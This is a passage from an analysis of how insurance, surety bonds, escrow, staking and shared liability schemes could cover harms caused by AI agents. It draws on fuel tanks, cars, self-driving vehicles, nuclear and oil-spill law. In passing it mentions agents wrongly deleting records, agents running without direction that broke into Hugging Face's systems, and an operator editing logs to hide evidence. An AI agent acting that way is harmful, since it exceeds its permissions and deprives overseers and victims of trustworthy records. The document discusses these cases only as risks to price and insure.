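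### Evidence from fuel tanks and cars

Underground fuel tanks allow a rare comparison between insurers that charge according to risk and a public fund that does not. American rules require the owners of petrol stations and similar sites to show that they can pay for a leak, generally up to $500,000 or $1 million per incident. Many states set up a fund that met this requirement for owners and charged them all the same, whatever the condition of their tanks. Michigan's fund ran out of money in 1995, and owners there had to buy cover from private insurers, which charged more for old and poorly protected tanks.

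In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White used 14 years of records on individual sites to compare Michigan, which switched to private insurance, with nearby states that kept their funds. The switch reduced leaks by more than 20%. Over eight years, Michigan had more than 3,000 fewer leaks as a result, which avoided over $400 million in cleanup costs and environmental harm. Owners had a reason to close or replace their worst tanks before they leaked, because doing so lowered the premium.

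This is good evidence that pricing by risk can prevent accidents, even under the kind of broad, low-limit mandate that Trout expects to achieve little. The main reservation is that owners have more reason to report a leak when a state fund will pay for the cleanup, so some of the fall may reflect less reporting. The study also compares private insurance with a badly designed public fund, so it does not show that compulsory insurance does better than liability alone.

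Car insurance provides evidence closer to that question, and the result is less encouraging. Massachusetts made cover compulsory in 1927, and nearly every other state eventually followed. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004), Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia examined all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. People may buy more insurance where driving is dangerous, which would distort a simple comparison of insurance rates and road deaths, so they used changes in state insurance laws to isolate the effect of insuring more drivers.

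One study of car insurance laws found that wider insurance led to more road deaths, as one would expect if insured drivers take less care. It also found that no-fault laws, which limit drivers' liability to one another, raised deaths by about 6%. The study's method assumes that the insurance laws affected deaths only by getting more drivers insured, which is hard to verify because states often change several road policies at once.

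The two studies fit Shavell's theory fairly well. An insurer can find out a tank's age and material. In the period Cohen and Dehejia studied, auto insurers could see a driver's age and accident record, but not whether the driver was speeding. A deployer's agents would be more like the tanks than the drivers if insurers could inspect the agents' permissions and logs instead of relying on a questionnaire.

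### The liability behind the policy

A liability policy pays only what its holder legally owes, so an insurance mandate is only as strong as the liability rule behind it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a draft state report, objects on this ground to the idea that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they cause. If courts rarely find deployers negligent, insurers will have few claims to pay and little reason to inspect deployers. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* therefore recommends strict liability for some AI harms, along with mandatory insurance for certain uses.

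In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, tort scholar Mark Geistfeld warns that this combination could cost the public more than it saves, because many victims already have their own insurance, such as health cover. Under strict liability, businesses would insure the same injuries a second time and pass on the cost in higher prices. Even if strict liability made AI safer, the added safety might not be worth the extra cost.

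The objection is strongest for bodily injuries, which health insurers already cover, and weaker when the victim's own policy may not pay. According to Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*, most current cyber policies apply to an unauthorised human intruder or to malicious code that a human deployed. Hugging Face has cyber insurance, but an attack by agents that nobody was directing does not clearly meet either condition.

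Shavell also questions using mandates mainly to compensate victims. He cites a survey in which victims received only 42% of what defendants paid out, while lawyers and others took the rest. He thinks the better argument for compulsory insurance is that it can improve incentives.

### What insurers sold in 2026

Much of the insurance for agents in 2026 was unintentional. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) finds that most of insurers' exposure to agents is in "silent" cover, meaning ordinary policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, puts the share above 90%. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* has 37 authors, including people from insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI, but its lead author's employer sells insurance that explicitly covers AI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared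 for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry consider the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

Insurers have begun to remove the silent cover. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. The exclusion's definition of generative AI includes any system trained on data that can create text, images, audio, video or code (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*), so it would apply to most current agents.

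Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers have filed to use AI exclusions and that state regulators have approved over 80% of these requests. W.R. Berkley's wording excludes any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose cover merely because the claimant mentions AI. The filings may overstate how far insurers are retreating, since AIG has said it has no current plans to use the exclusion it filed. Still, Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

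Specialist policies cover part of the gap. Armilla sells up to $25 million of cover per customer for AI errors and underperformance, and AIUC sells up to $50 million. Munich Re pays if a system misses an accuracy target agreed in advance. AXA XL covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but not those that use an outside service such as ChatGPT, so it excludes most small deployers.

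In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers that Allen cites, over 90% wanted protection tailored to AI, and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. Brokers have found this cover harder to sell than those answers suggest. Snape (2026), in *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*, reports that the head of the broker CRC Specialty thinks many customers may not buy until there are real losses. Survey respondents could say yes without spending anything, and the firms with the fewest assets have the least reason to pay for cover. A mandate would fix weak demand, but insurers would still offer too little cover.

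Developers have little outside insurance. Allen cites a report that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, less than a sixth of the minimum in Trout's narrow mandate. OpenAI's standard terms also limit its liability to a business customer to the customer's fees from the previous 12 months, apart from certain intellectual property claims. A deployer that pays $20,000 a year for a model and faces a $10 million claim could therefore recover at most $20,000 from OpenAI. An outside victim who hasn't agreed to those terms could still sue OpenAI for the full amount.

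### Identical agents that fail together

Insurers can easily manage a large number of separate accidents. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million accident in a year. It expects ten accidents and $100 million of claims. If the accidents are independent, the chance of more than 20 in a year is below 0.2%, so $200 million is nearly always enough to cover the claims.

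Now suppose that all 1,000 agents run on the same model and fail only when that model fails. Expected claims are still $100 million a year, but the insurer owes nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. If holding that much capital costs 8% a year more than the money earns, the insurer must charge an extra $800 million a year. Each deployer's premium rises from a little over $100,000 to about $900,000, although its own agent is no more dangerous.

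Autonomous agents can cause both isolated and widespread losses. An agent that deletes the wrong records because its deployer gave it confusing instructions will not cause the same accident elsewhere. But a flaw in the model, a bad update or an attack that works on every copy could affect thousands of deployers at once. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Allen compares the danger to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a faulty update to security software disabled computers at many unrelated organisations.

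Insurers normally pass some of their risk to reinsurers, which insure other insurers, but reinsurers also rely on losses being spread out. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures of the companies that supply models, at least for now. This would keep insurers solvent and leave deployers covered for the mistakes they can do most to prevent. However, if a mandate allowed this exclusion, victims of a shared failure would depend on what the deployer or developer could pay.

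### Helping insurers see what they cover

Three of Allen's four proposals are about information and clear wording, and the fourth is a government backstop for catastrophic losses. He would start with a federal database where companies could report AI incidents anonymously and with some legal protection, as pilots report near misses. Reporting severe incidents would be compulsory in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Schwarcz and Wolff also favour compulsory reporting, although they are much more sceptical of insurance. Their agreement is a good reason to begin with incident reporting, because regulators could use the data even if insurers never did.

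Allen also proposes that state and federal officials agree on how broad AI exclusions should be, and that insurers be required to declare whether each kind of policy covers AI. Lloyd's of London phased in a similar rule for cyber risks from 2019. Some insurers would respond with more exclusions, but customers would at least discover the gap in their coverage before they had a claim.

Allen's most ambitious proposal is for governments to license independent organisations to inspect AI systems. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 that allows up to five such organisations in a pilot from July 2027. A deployer that passes an inspection will be able to use the result as evidence in a civil lawsuit. Reliable inspections would let insurers give careful customers a discount, which would address the condition that matters most in Shavell's model. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, paid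 for Allen's study.

Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own inspectors, much as banks paid the agencies that gave high ratings to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that states would license the inspectors and forbid them to own shares in the companies they check, and that insurers relying on an inspection would still have their own money at risk. That money is a weaker safeguard if passing an inspection also reduces the company's liability, because the insurer would face fewer claims and have less reason to care whether the inspection was any good. Under a bill in Ohio, a company that passed would be presumed not liable for the harms covered by the inspection unless the victim had clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, such as deceiving the inspector. Letting insurers choose the inspectors, without changing the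 company's liability, would avoid both problems.

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think insurers need less help. According to Allen, they argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", because ordinary policies already pay some AI claims and a separate market will grow, as one did for cyber risks. They may be right, but the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature.

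None of Allen's proposals would make insurance compulsory. Specialist insurers already offer limits high enough to meet a requirement of $10 million for each deployer, but imposing one now would let those few insurers decide who may run an agent. California had a similar problem with old oil wells, whose sales nearly stopped once buyers needed full bonds that few companies wanted to write. A lower initial requirement that rose as insurers gained experience would leave some victims of large accidents unpaid, but it would be less likely to shut out careful deployers.

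## Bonds and collateral for AI agents

Before a company tests self-driving vehicles on public roads, a 2012 California law requires it to show that it could pay $5 million in damages. The rule has been in force long enough to be compared with real accidents. Proposals for software agents are much newer, and researchers have so far tested them only in simulations and on recorded data.

### California's rule for self-driving vehicles

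A company can meet the requirement with insurance, a surety bond or self-insurance. The California Senate Rules Committee's *Bill Analysis* (2012) lists the same $5 million amount for testing and for later use by the public. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Bill Analysis* (2012) says the guarantee for public use should compensate people for injuries and property damage caused by defects in the technology. Neither analysis explains why the amount is $5 million.

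Under the California Code of Regulations' *Surety Bond*, the surety pays only after a court has issued a final judgment for injury, death or property damage and the company has failed to pay it. Under the Code's *Certificate of Self-Insurance*, a company can insure itself if it has had an audited net worth of at least $5 million over the previous three years and has no unpaid judgments from collisions. A vehicle company worth exactly $5 million can promise its entire net worth, even though a serious accident might also destroy the business. American coal companies, by contrast, could self-bond for no more than a quarter of their tangible net worth in the United States.

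California revised its rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026 and opened its roads to driverless trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Companies can apparently test these trucks with the same $5 million guarantee that legislators chose for cars 14 years ago. The January text of the testing rules, California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), kept the amount and the three ways to provide it. The list of main changes in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) does not mention the guarantee.

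One serious injury can cost more than the $5 million guarantee. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise settled with her for $8 million to $12 million. The guarantee would have covered roughly 40% to 60% of that amount. She did not have to rely on the legal minimum because Cruise's parent company, General Motors, was rich.

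Most claims are probably far smaller. Coverager's *Waymo releases new study with Swiss Re* describes a study by the robotaxi company Waymo and a reinsurer that found two injury claims and nine property damage claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 injury claims and 78 property damage claims expected for human drivers. Both injury claims were still open, and the counts do not show what any claim cost. However, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), 183 of the 218 injury crashes that autonomous vehicle companies had reported to federal regulators since 2021 caused only minor injuries.

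Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025. At the rate in the Swiss Re study, that distance would produce about five injury claims. The $5 million guarantee would easily cover five minor injuries but not one like the pedestrian's. The required amount also does not grow with the fleet, so a company with 1,000 cars needs no larger guarantee than a company with one.

### Escrow for work that a user can check

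*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guarantee that applies to each job instead of each company. Its Agentic Risk Standard, published in April 2026, sets rules for holding and paying out money when a user hires an AI agent. Two of the six authors work at t54.ai, which hosts the standard's code, and one works at Virtuals, which has its own system for transactions between agents.

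The simplest jobs put only the agent's fee at risk. Suppose a user hires an agent to make slides. The user and the service provider first sign an agreement that states the task, the fee, the deadline and the test for success. The user pays the fee into escrow, an account that neither side can draw on alone. When the agent delivers the slides, an evaluator checks them against the agreement and either releases the fee to the provider or returns it to the user.

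Escrow for the fee is not enough if the agent must handle the user's money before anyone can check the result. Hua and colleagues give the example of Andy, who wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars and agrees to pay a $2 fee. The job then runs as follows:

1. The provider asks an underwriter, a company that takes on risk for a premium, to cover the $10. The underwriter quotes a premium of 20 cents and asks the provider for $1 of collateral.
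2. Andy pays the premium, and the provider locks up the $1.
3. Andy's side approves the release of the $10. The agent makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt.
4. The evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement. If the exchange went as planned, the provider gets the $2 fee and its $1 back.
5. If the exchange failed in a way the policy covers, Andy gets the fee back and files a claim. The underwriter pays his loss up to the policy limit, and the provider can lose its collateral.

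If Andy declines the premium or the provider refuses to post collateral, Andy can cancel the job or accept the whole risk himself.

If the agent loses all $10, the underwriter pays $9 beyond the collateral. A 20-cent premium therefore covers the underwriter's expected loss only if the agent fails on fewer than about one in 45 jobs. The provider loses $3, including the fee, which gives it some reason to avoid mistakes. But $3 would not deter a dishonest provider that could keep the $10.

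### A simulation of 5,000 jobs

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs that put users' money at risk. The typical job involved about $55, though a few large ones raised the average to about $112. Failure probabilities varied between providers and averaged 15%, and when a job failed, the user lost all the money at risk in it. The underwriter asked for more collateral from riskier providers. Users judged each provider from a noisy record of 100 past jobs and bought cover if the premium was less than the loss they expected.

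The chance that a provider would agree to post collateral fell from 90% when the underwriter asked for almost nothing to 10% when it asked for the full value of the job. After a refusal, half the users went ahead without cover and half cancelled.

Cover reduced users' losses most when it was cheap. When the underwriter knew every provider's true risk and added no markup to its premiums, users chose cover for 44.6% of jobs and their average loss fell by 61%. With a 100% markup, they chose cover for only 12.6% of jobs and their average loss fell by 24%.

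In the run without a markup, each premium equalled the expected claim after collateral, and the underwriter ended $1,412 in debt. With a 10% markup, it made $3,419. Hua and colleagues conclude that premiums must exceed expected claims. Real insurers need that margin to pay staff and survive bad years, but the simulation adds little evidence for it. Without a markup, the underwriter should break even on average, so the small deficit was probably bad luck.

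Poor risk estimates did far more damage. An underwriter that missed every risk charged nothing for cover. Users took the cover for 82% of jobs, and the underwriter lost $67,483, compared with roughly $84,000 in expected losses from all 5,000 jobs. Users' losses fell by as much as 91% under this kind of mispricing, but a real underwriter would run out of money and stop paying claims. High demand for cover can therefore mean that the price is too low.

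Collateral also reduced the failure rate, by about 31% when the underwriter asked for some collateral even from fairly safe providers, and by only 7% when it asked for almost none until the risk was high. But each provider's failure probability was fixed, so collateral could not make providers more careful. It prevented failures only by stopping jobs, some of which may have been worth doing.

For that reason, the simulation cannot show whether collateral deters carelessness, which is the main reason to require it. It also assumes that everyone learns the true outcome, that failures are independent and that nobody cheats. Hua and colleagues say they did not try to match real failure rates. Their results show how the parts of the standard affect one another under these assumptions, but not how much money the standard would save real users.

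### Stakes that an operator can lose

Staking is closer to a cash bond. An agent or its operator locks up money before the agent starts work and forfeits some or all of it if someone proves misconduct. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that Hu and Chen (2025) proposed a decentralised staking mechanism for autonomous agents.

The stake needed to prevent deliberate misconduct depends on how often someone can prove it. Suppose an operator could gain $3,000 by cheating a customer. If victims can prove half of such cases, any stake above $6,000 makes cheating unprofitable on average. If they can prove one case in ten, the stake must exceed $30,000.

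A stake discourages carelessness much as an insurance deductible does. For the agent that tidies databases, a stake above $12,500 would make the $10 review worthwhile if every accident led to forfeiture. That is a quarter of the $50,000 harm, so a stake can encourage care without being large enough to compensate the victim.

Software can pay out a stake quickly if the misconduct is easy to verify, such as a payment above an agreed limit, but it cannot detect bad advice as easily. Xu and colleagues add that staking proposals take the size of the loss as given, so somebody still has to estimate it before choosing a stake.

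### Prices based on what agents did

Xu and colleagues propose estimating the loss from traces, which are step-by-step records of an agent's actions. Their method, published in June 2026, treats each combination of customer, task and trace as a separate risk, because the same command might be harmless on a test database and disastrous at a bank.

The method first sorts the actions in a trace into types, such as reading, writing, deleting or making a payment. It then scores each action on five features: how hard it is to reverse, how much it could affect, how uncertain its effects are, how late it comes in the job, and how clearly any loss could be traced to it. Finally, fixed rules combine the scores with the customer's assets and the insurance terms. The expected claim is

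L = p v (1 − ρ) E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

where p is the chance of a claim, v is how clearly the evidence connects the loss to the agent, ρ is the share of the loss that the customer keeps, S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible and C is the policy limit. E stands for the average over possible losses. Suppose p is 1%, v is 0.8, the customer keeps 10%, and any loss would be $60,000. With a $10,000 deductible and a $40,000 limit, the expected claim is $288. The premium adds a margin and a charge based on the average claim in the worst 5% of cases.

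On simulated customers, the method's average pricing error was $569 a job, compared with about $17,700 when everyone who used the same product paid the same price. That flat price overcharged customers with little at stake by $17,000 to $20,000 a job and undercharged some financial firms by as much as $55,000.

These figures probably overstate how well the method would predict real claims. Insurers do not yet have a history of settled claims for agents, so the "true" losses came from the same kind of rules that set the prices. Experts accepted 295 of 300 loss estimates unchanged, which suggests the rules are reasonable but does not replace claims data. On 5,000 recorded coding jobs, the risk score had an AUC of 0.637, meaning it ranked a bad job as riskier than a good one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

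Traces may be more useful for preventing losses than for pricing them. An insurer could require a human review whenever the review costs less than the claims it is likely to avoid. This approach cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72% when applied to 1,000 real coding records, although rules again supplied the dollar values. The scoring also assumes that reading data cannot cause a loss on its own. That assumption works for deleted databases but not for break-ins such as the one at Hugging Face, where unauthorised access was much of the harm.

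Xu and colleagues also show that the method is limited because an insurer needs more records as the number of features describing the agent's behaviour grows. An agent with a fixed role, such as updating customer addresses, can do only a limited range of things, so an insurer can use its past jobs to help predict the next one. An agent that may attempt anything has no comparable history, and they conclude that it cannot be insured on its own.

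### Who posts the money, and for how many copies

California places the duty on the company that equips a vehicle with autonomous technology, even if another company built the vehicle. By analogy, the deployer would post the bond for an agent, because it gives a general model its tools and permissions. Under the Agentic Risk Standard, the service provider posts the collateral. The provider will often be the deployer, but the standard does not specify which company must ultimately bear the loss. A staking scheme that accepts money from the agent's own account also leaves this unspecified.

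A fixed stake gives less protection the more copies of an agent it covers. Suppose an operator stakes $10,000 and runs 1,000 copies. If a faulty update leads 500 of them to cause $1,000 of damage each, the stake covers only 2% of the victims' $500,000 in losses. Even if only one copy causes harm, forfeiting the stake could leave the other 999 running with no collateral behind them.

The Agentic Risk Standard largely avoids this problem for the jobs it covers because the provider must post new collateral for each one. A thousand simultaneous jobs like Andy's would tie up $1,000. Trace-based premiums also rise with the number of jobs. Neither the collateral nor the premiums protect the underwriter if many copies fail together. Xu and colleagues recommend coverage limits, reinsurance or public support for that case.

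A regulator could instead require a stake for each copy, but it would have to know how many were running. California's testing rules make companies identify each vehicle by details such as its identification number and licence plate. Copies of software are harder to count because they have no licence plates and an operator can start or delete them in seconds. A stake would be easier to check where an agent needs someone else's permission, such as when it asks a bank to move money.

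### New names after a forfeiture

An operator that loses its stake can start again with a new account. If each account requires a $10,000 stake and fraud brings in $15,000 before anyone proves it, the operator gains $5,000 each time. The stake therefore has to exceed what an operator could take before it is caught, unless the operator also has a valuable reputation to lose.

None of the agent proposals fully prevents providers from escaping a bad record by taking a new name. Users in the simulation judged providers by their past jobs, but providers could not discard a bad record, though a real provider might. The standard can work with payment systems from Google and Mastercard that verify whether a user authorised an agent to spend money, but those systems do not stop a provider from returning under another name. An insurer using traces could charge newcomers more because they have no history.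 That would make changing names expensive, but honest newcomers would also pay more.

California ties its permits to companies. The state revoked Cruise's permit after the 2023 accident, and Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver. A similar rule for agents would have to link each account to a registered company and require checks on who controls that company, so that the owners of a banned operator could not set up a new one.

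### Disputed forfeitures

Under the Agentic Risk Standard, an evaluator decides whether the agent met the agreement. This is easy for Andy's currency exchange because the receipt comes from the bank, which has no stake in the dispute. If he had ordered a market report, he and the provider might disagree about whether it was any good. Hua and colleagues leave open which disputes software should settle and which should go to human arbitrators or courts.

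The choice of evaluator also matters because a marketplace that earns commissions from providers might favour them. California avoids this problem by making its bond depend on a court judgment, but a victim may wait years for one. Automatic payment is therefore best for small losses that an independent record can prove.

Xu and colleagues would adjust the cover to the quality of the evidence. A policy could pay normally for a deletion recorded in a log, but have a lower limit for claims that a model's answer was wrong. This is sensible if the log is reliable. An operator that could edit the log could hide evidence against itself, so the insurer or another outsider needs to keep a copy.

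### Strangers and late discoveries

California's bond protects people who never agreed to its terms. A pedestrian with an unpaid judgment can claim on it without having used the company's cars. The Agentic Risk Standard, by contrast, covers the user who requested the job. If Andy's agent broke into another company's computers while changing his $10, that company could not file a claim under the standard. It would have to sue, and by then the provider might already have its $1 back.

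Trace-based underwriting could cover harm to strangers if the policy insured the operator's liability to them, but Xu and colleagues mainly price losses to the customer who uses the agent. A staking scheme could allow claims from anyone. Strangers would still need to learn which agent harmed them. They would also have to accept the scheme's process for deciding claims, unless a law let courts order payment from the stake. Private agreements cannot create such a law or force every operator to join.

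Some harm also appears after the money has been returned. In the Agentic Risk Standard, the agreement sets the deadline for claims, and the job closes once the final payments are complete. Hua and colleagues treat tax filing as a job that risks only the agent's fee, but warn that a mistake can lead to penalties and audits. A tax authority may find the mistake long after the user has approved the return and released the fee.

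A longer claim period would help, but it costs more. If capital costs 8% a year, locking up $1,000 for three years costs $240, which few providers would accept for a $200 tax return. An insurance policy that covers mistakes made during its term, even if the customer discovers them later, would be cheaper because the insurer can use the same capital to back many returns.

### Work that suits a bond

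Bonds suit some agent tasks for the same reasons they suit building contracts. Suppose a provider agrees to move a company's customer records to a new system by 1 June. The company can check that every record arrived, and can get a quote from another firm to finish the job. If that would cost $20,000, the provider could post a $20,000 surety bond.

The closest parallel to a miner's duty is restoring a system after an agent has changed it. Before an agent reorganises a database, the provider could promise to return the database to its original state if the customer rejects the result. An engineer can estimate the cost from the size of the database and the quality of the backups. A bond for retiring the agent could also cover deleting its copies of the customer's data, though the customer would need an audit to look for hidden copies.

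Currency exchanges and purchases within a fixed budget are also good candidates for bonds, because a receipt shows what happened and the user's money limits the direct loss. A bond fits badly when the agent has a broad goal, such as turning $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The agent could act honestly and still fail because nobody wanted the products, or it could harm a supplier in a way nobody thought to include in the terms. Liability insurance is better suited to the supplier's loss.

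## Losses larger than any bond

Liability insurance can compensate a supplier who loses $50,000, but no insurer covers a loss of $100 billion. Suppose a developer's agents have a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of shutting down a country's payment systems, which would cost other people that much. The expected loss is $10 million a year. A developer worth $20 billion could pay only a fifth of the damage, so it bears $2 million of the expected loss and its victims bear the other $8 million.

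A safeguard that cost $3 million a year and halved the risk would save society $5 million a year but the developer only $1 million, so the developer would go without it.

### The cost of a full bond

With a $100 billion cash bond, the developer would bear the whole loss and would find the safeguard worth buying. But if capital costs 8% a year and the deposit earns nothing, the bond would cost $8 billion a year, or 800 times the expected loss. If the deposit earned 5%, the bond would still cost $3 billion a year, or 300 times the expected loss. The developer is worth only $20 billion, so it couldn't raise the deposit anyway.

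| Harm | Yearly chance | Expected loss a year | Cost of a full cash bond a year | Bond cost as a multiple of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 in 10 | $100,000 | $80,000 | 0.8 |
| $10 million | 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $800,000 | 8 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | $80 million | 80 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $8 billion | 800 |

The last column is the cost of capital divided by the yearly chance of the harm, so it does not depend on the size of the harm. A full cash bond is wasteful for any rare harm, even a modest one, and when the harm is vast, nobody has the money to post one.

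Mine reclamation has neither problem, because the work is almost certain to be needed and its cost has a rough upper limit. Insurers also look for a limit on the possible loss. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) includes a bounded maximum loss among its six tests of insurability, and an agent with access to shared infrastructure may fail that test.

A smaller bond would do little good here. A $1 billion deposit would cost $80 million a year, cover only 1% of the loss, and add nothing to the $20 billion the developer already stands to lose.

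Because no bond could cover losses this large, most proposals collect the money from other companies, investors or taxpayers after the disaster, rather than holding it in advance. One proposal instead charges the developer in smaller cases, before any disaster.

### Nuclear accidents and the Price-Anderson Act

The United States has for decades required reactor owners to share the cost of nuclear accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, each nuclear site must carry $500 million of liability insurance, the most that insurers currently offer. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme split the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. These payments could raise another $15 billion, and a 5% surcharge would bring the total, including the insurance, to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research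 Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The industry owes nothing above that limit, and Congress would decide whether to pay victims more.

An accident that cost the public $8.1 billion would exhaust the site's insurance and leave reactor owners to pay $7.6 billion, or $80 million per reactor. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the money would take over three years. Collecting the full $158 million per reactor would take more than six.

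Because owners pay only after an accident, the industry does not have to keep $15 billion in reserve. The first layer is also cheap. The *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the NRC, which licenses American reactors, puts the average 2025 premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million, or 0.2% of the cover.

The scheme's largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No American accident has yet gone beyond the first layer, so nobody knows how well the shared payments would work.

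Critics call the liability limit an unjustified subsidy. If a reactor had a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a $100 billion accident, the expected cost to the public would be about $8.4 million a year, because the public would bear $83.7 billion of the damage if the accident happened. The Congressional Research Service compares the limit with the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, where damage to the public has exceeded $90 billion. Liability for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be limited to $47.8 billion.

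Supporters reply that victims get an assured source of money. This is a good answer if the owner is not very rich. A company with $5 billion in assets could pay no more than that itself, so its victims are better off with a limited claim on the whole industry than with an unlimited claim on one bankrupt firm.

The reply does not address deterrence. Without the act, that company could lose up to $5 billion in damages, but under the act it pays the same $166 million per reactor as every careful owner. The risk of losing its plant is still a strong reason for care, but the scheme depends heavily on safety regulation to make up for the weaker liability.

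Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects the act as a model for AI because, he argues, nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe in the way regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, views the act more favourably because he expects insurers to do some of the regulating.

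Nuclear insurers have a fairly good record of judging risk. A 1981 study cited in Trout's later work found that their premiums implied serious core damage about once in 400 years of reactor operation, while an official study had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. But their policies covered only the first layer of losses, so the record is weaker evidence of how they would price a $100 billion loss.

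A liability limit would also protect wealthier AI developers more. With a $16 billion limit, the most a developer worth $20 billion could lose would fall by $4 billion, while the most a developer worth $200 billion could lose would fall by $184 billion.

### The oil spill limit that BP waived

American oil spill law also limits liability, and a disaster has caused losses far above the limit. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 made the operator of an offshore well pay all cleanup costs but at most $75 million in other damages, such as fishermen's lost income. The limit does not protect an operator that was grossly negligent or broke federal safety rules. A public fund, financed mainly by a tax on each barrel of oil, could pay up to $1 billion more for one spill.

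In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and oil leaked from BP's well for 87 days. BP waived the $75 million limit on its liability for damages and agreed to put $20 billion into a fund for claims. By 2018 it estimated its total cost, including cleanup and penalties, at about $65 billion.

BP could pay because it was one of the world's largest companies. It also had reason to pay, with other wells in the Gulf and a reputation to protect. The limit might not have applied anyway, since a federal judge found BP grossly negligent in 2014. An operator worth $1 billion could have caused the same spill and gone bankrupt early in the cleanup.

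Removing such limits need not mean insuring the whole risk, though their defenders usually argue that smaller companies could not get insurance without them. A small company could still drill with $1 billion at stake, and it would have a stronger reason to be careful than if the law protected most of that money. The victims of a large spill would still need someone else to pay for the damage the company could not cover.

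### Making developers pay for one another

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a leading developer caused a catastrophe and could not cover the damages, the other leading developers would owe the remainder. A formula would set each one's share according to its riskiness, using figures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. Unlike Price-Anderson, the proposal has no fixed limit on the total they could owe.

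Suppose five developers are each worth $20 billion, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of causing a $100 billion loss. If the other four split equally the $80 billion that the responsible developer can't pay, each developer expects to lose $8 million a year from the others' accidents and $2 million from its own.

The $3 million safeguard still saves the developer that buys it only $1 million, but it also saves each of the other four $1 million, for a total of $5 million. So the other developers have a reason to insist on the safeguard or help pay for it. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices and outside audits, and to share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour by AI systems. He suggests an antitrust exemption to remove doubt about whether competitors may cooperate in this way.

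One objection is that a developer will be less careful if its competitors pay for its mistakes. Friedman's main answer is that no one else would pay until the developer ran out of money, so it would have as much to lose as it does now. He also considers starting the payments earlier if a failing developer were close to a major safety breakthrough, but that exception would encourage struggling companies to promise breakthroughs.

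A more serious problem is that the five developers in the example could cover the $100 billion only by giving up everything they own. A disaster might also drive down the value of every AI company just when the developers had to pay. The actual leading developers are richer, but Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, which would be far more than they could pay.

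His formula also tracks a developer's size more closely than its carelessness. A developer with excellent safeguards could owe more than a reckless one that used half as much computing power. A formula based on inspections would give developers a better incentive to be careful, if they allowed the inspections.

### An insurer owned by the developers

A mutual insurer, which belongs to its policyholders, could do the inspecting. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose one that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. They argue that courts are slow and that most lawsuits end in settlements, with no expert investigation of what went wrong. All three work for the AI insurer AIUC, which could gain if insurers had a larger role.

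Unlike an ordinary insurer, a mutual would return any surplus to its members. Trout suggests that developers could also lend it engineers who understand the technology. If developers refused to form a mutual, he would have the government threaten to make commercial insurers create a joint pool, which would probably charge more than the mutual would.

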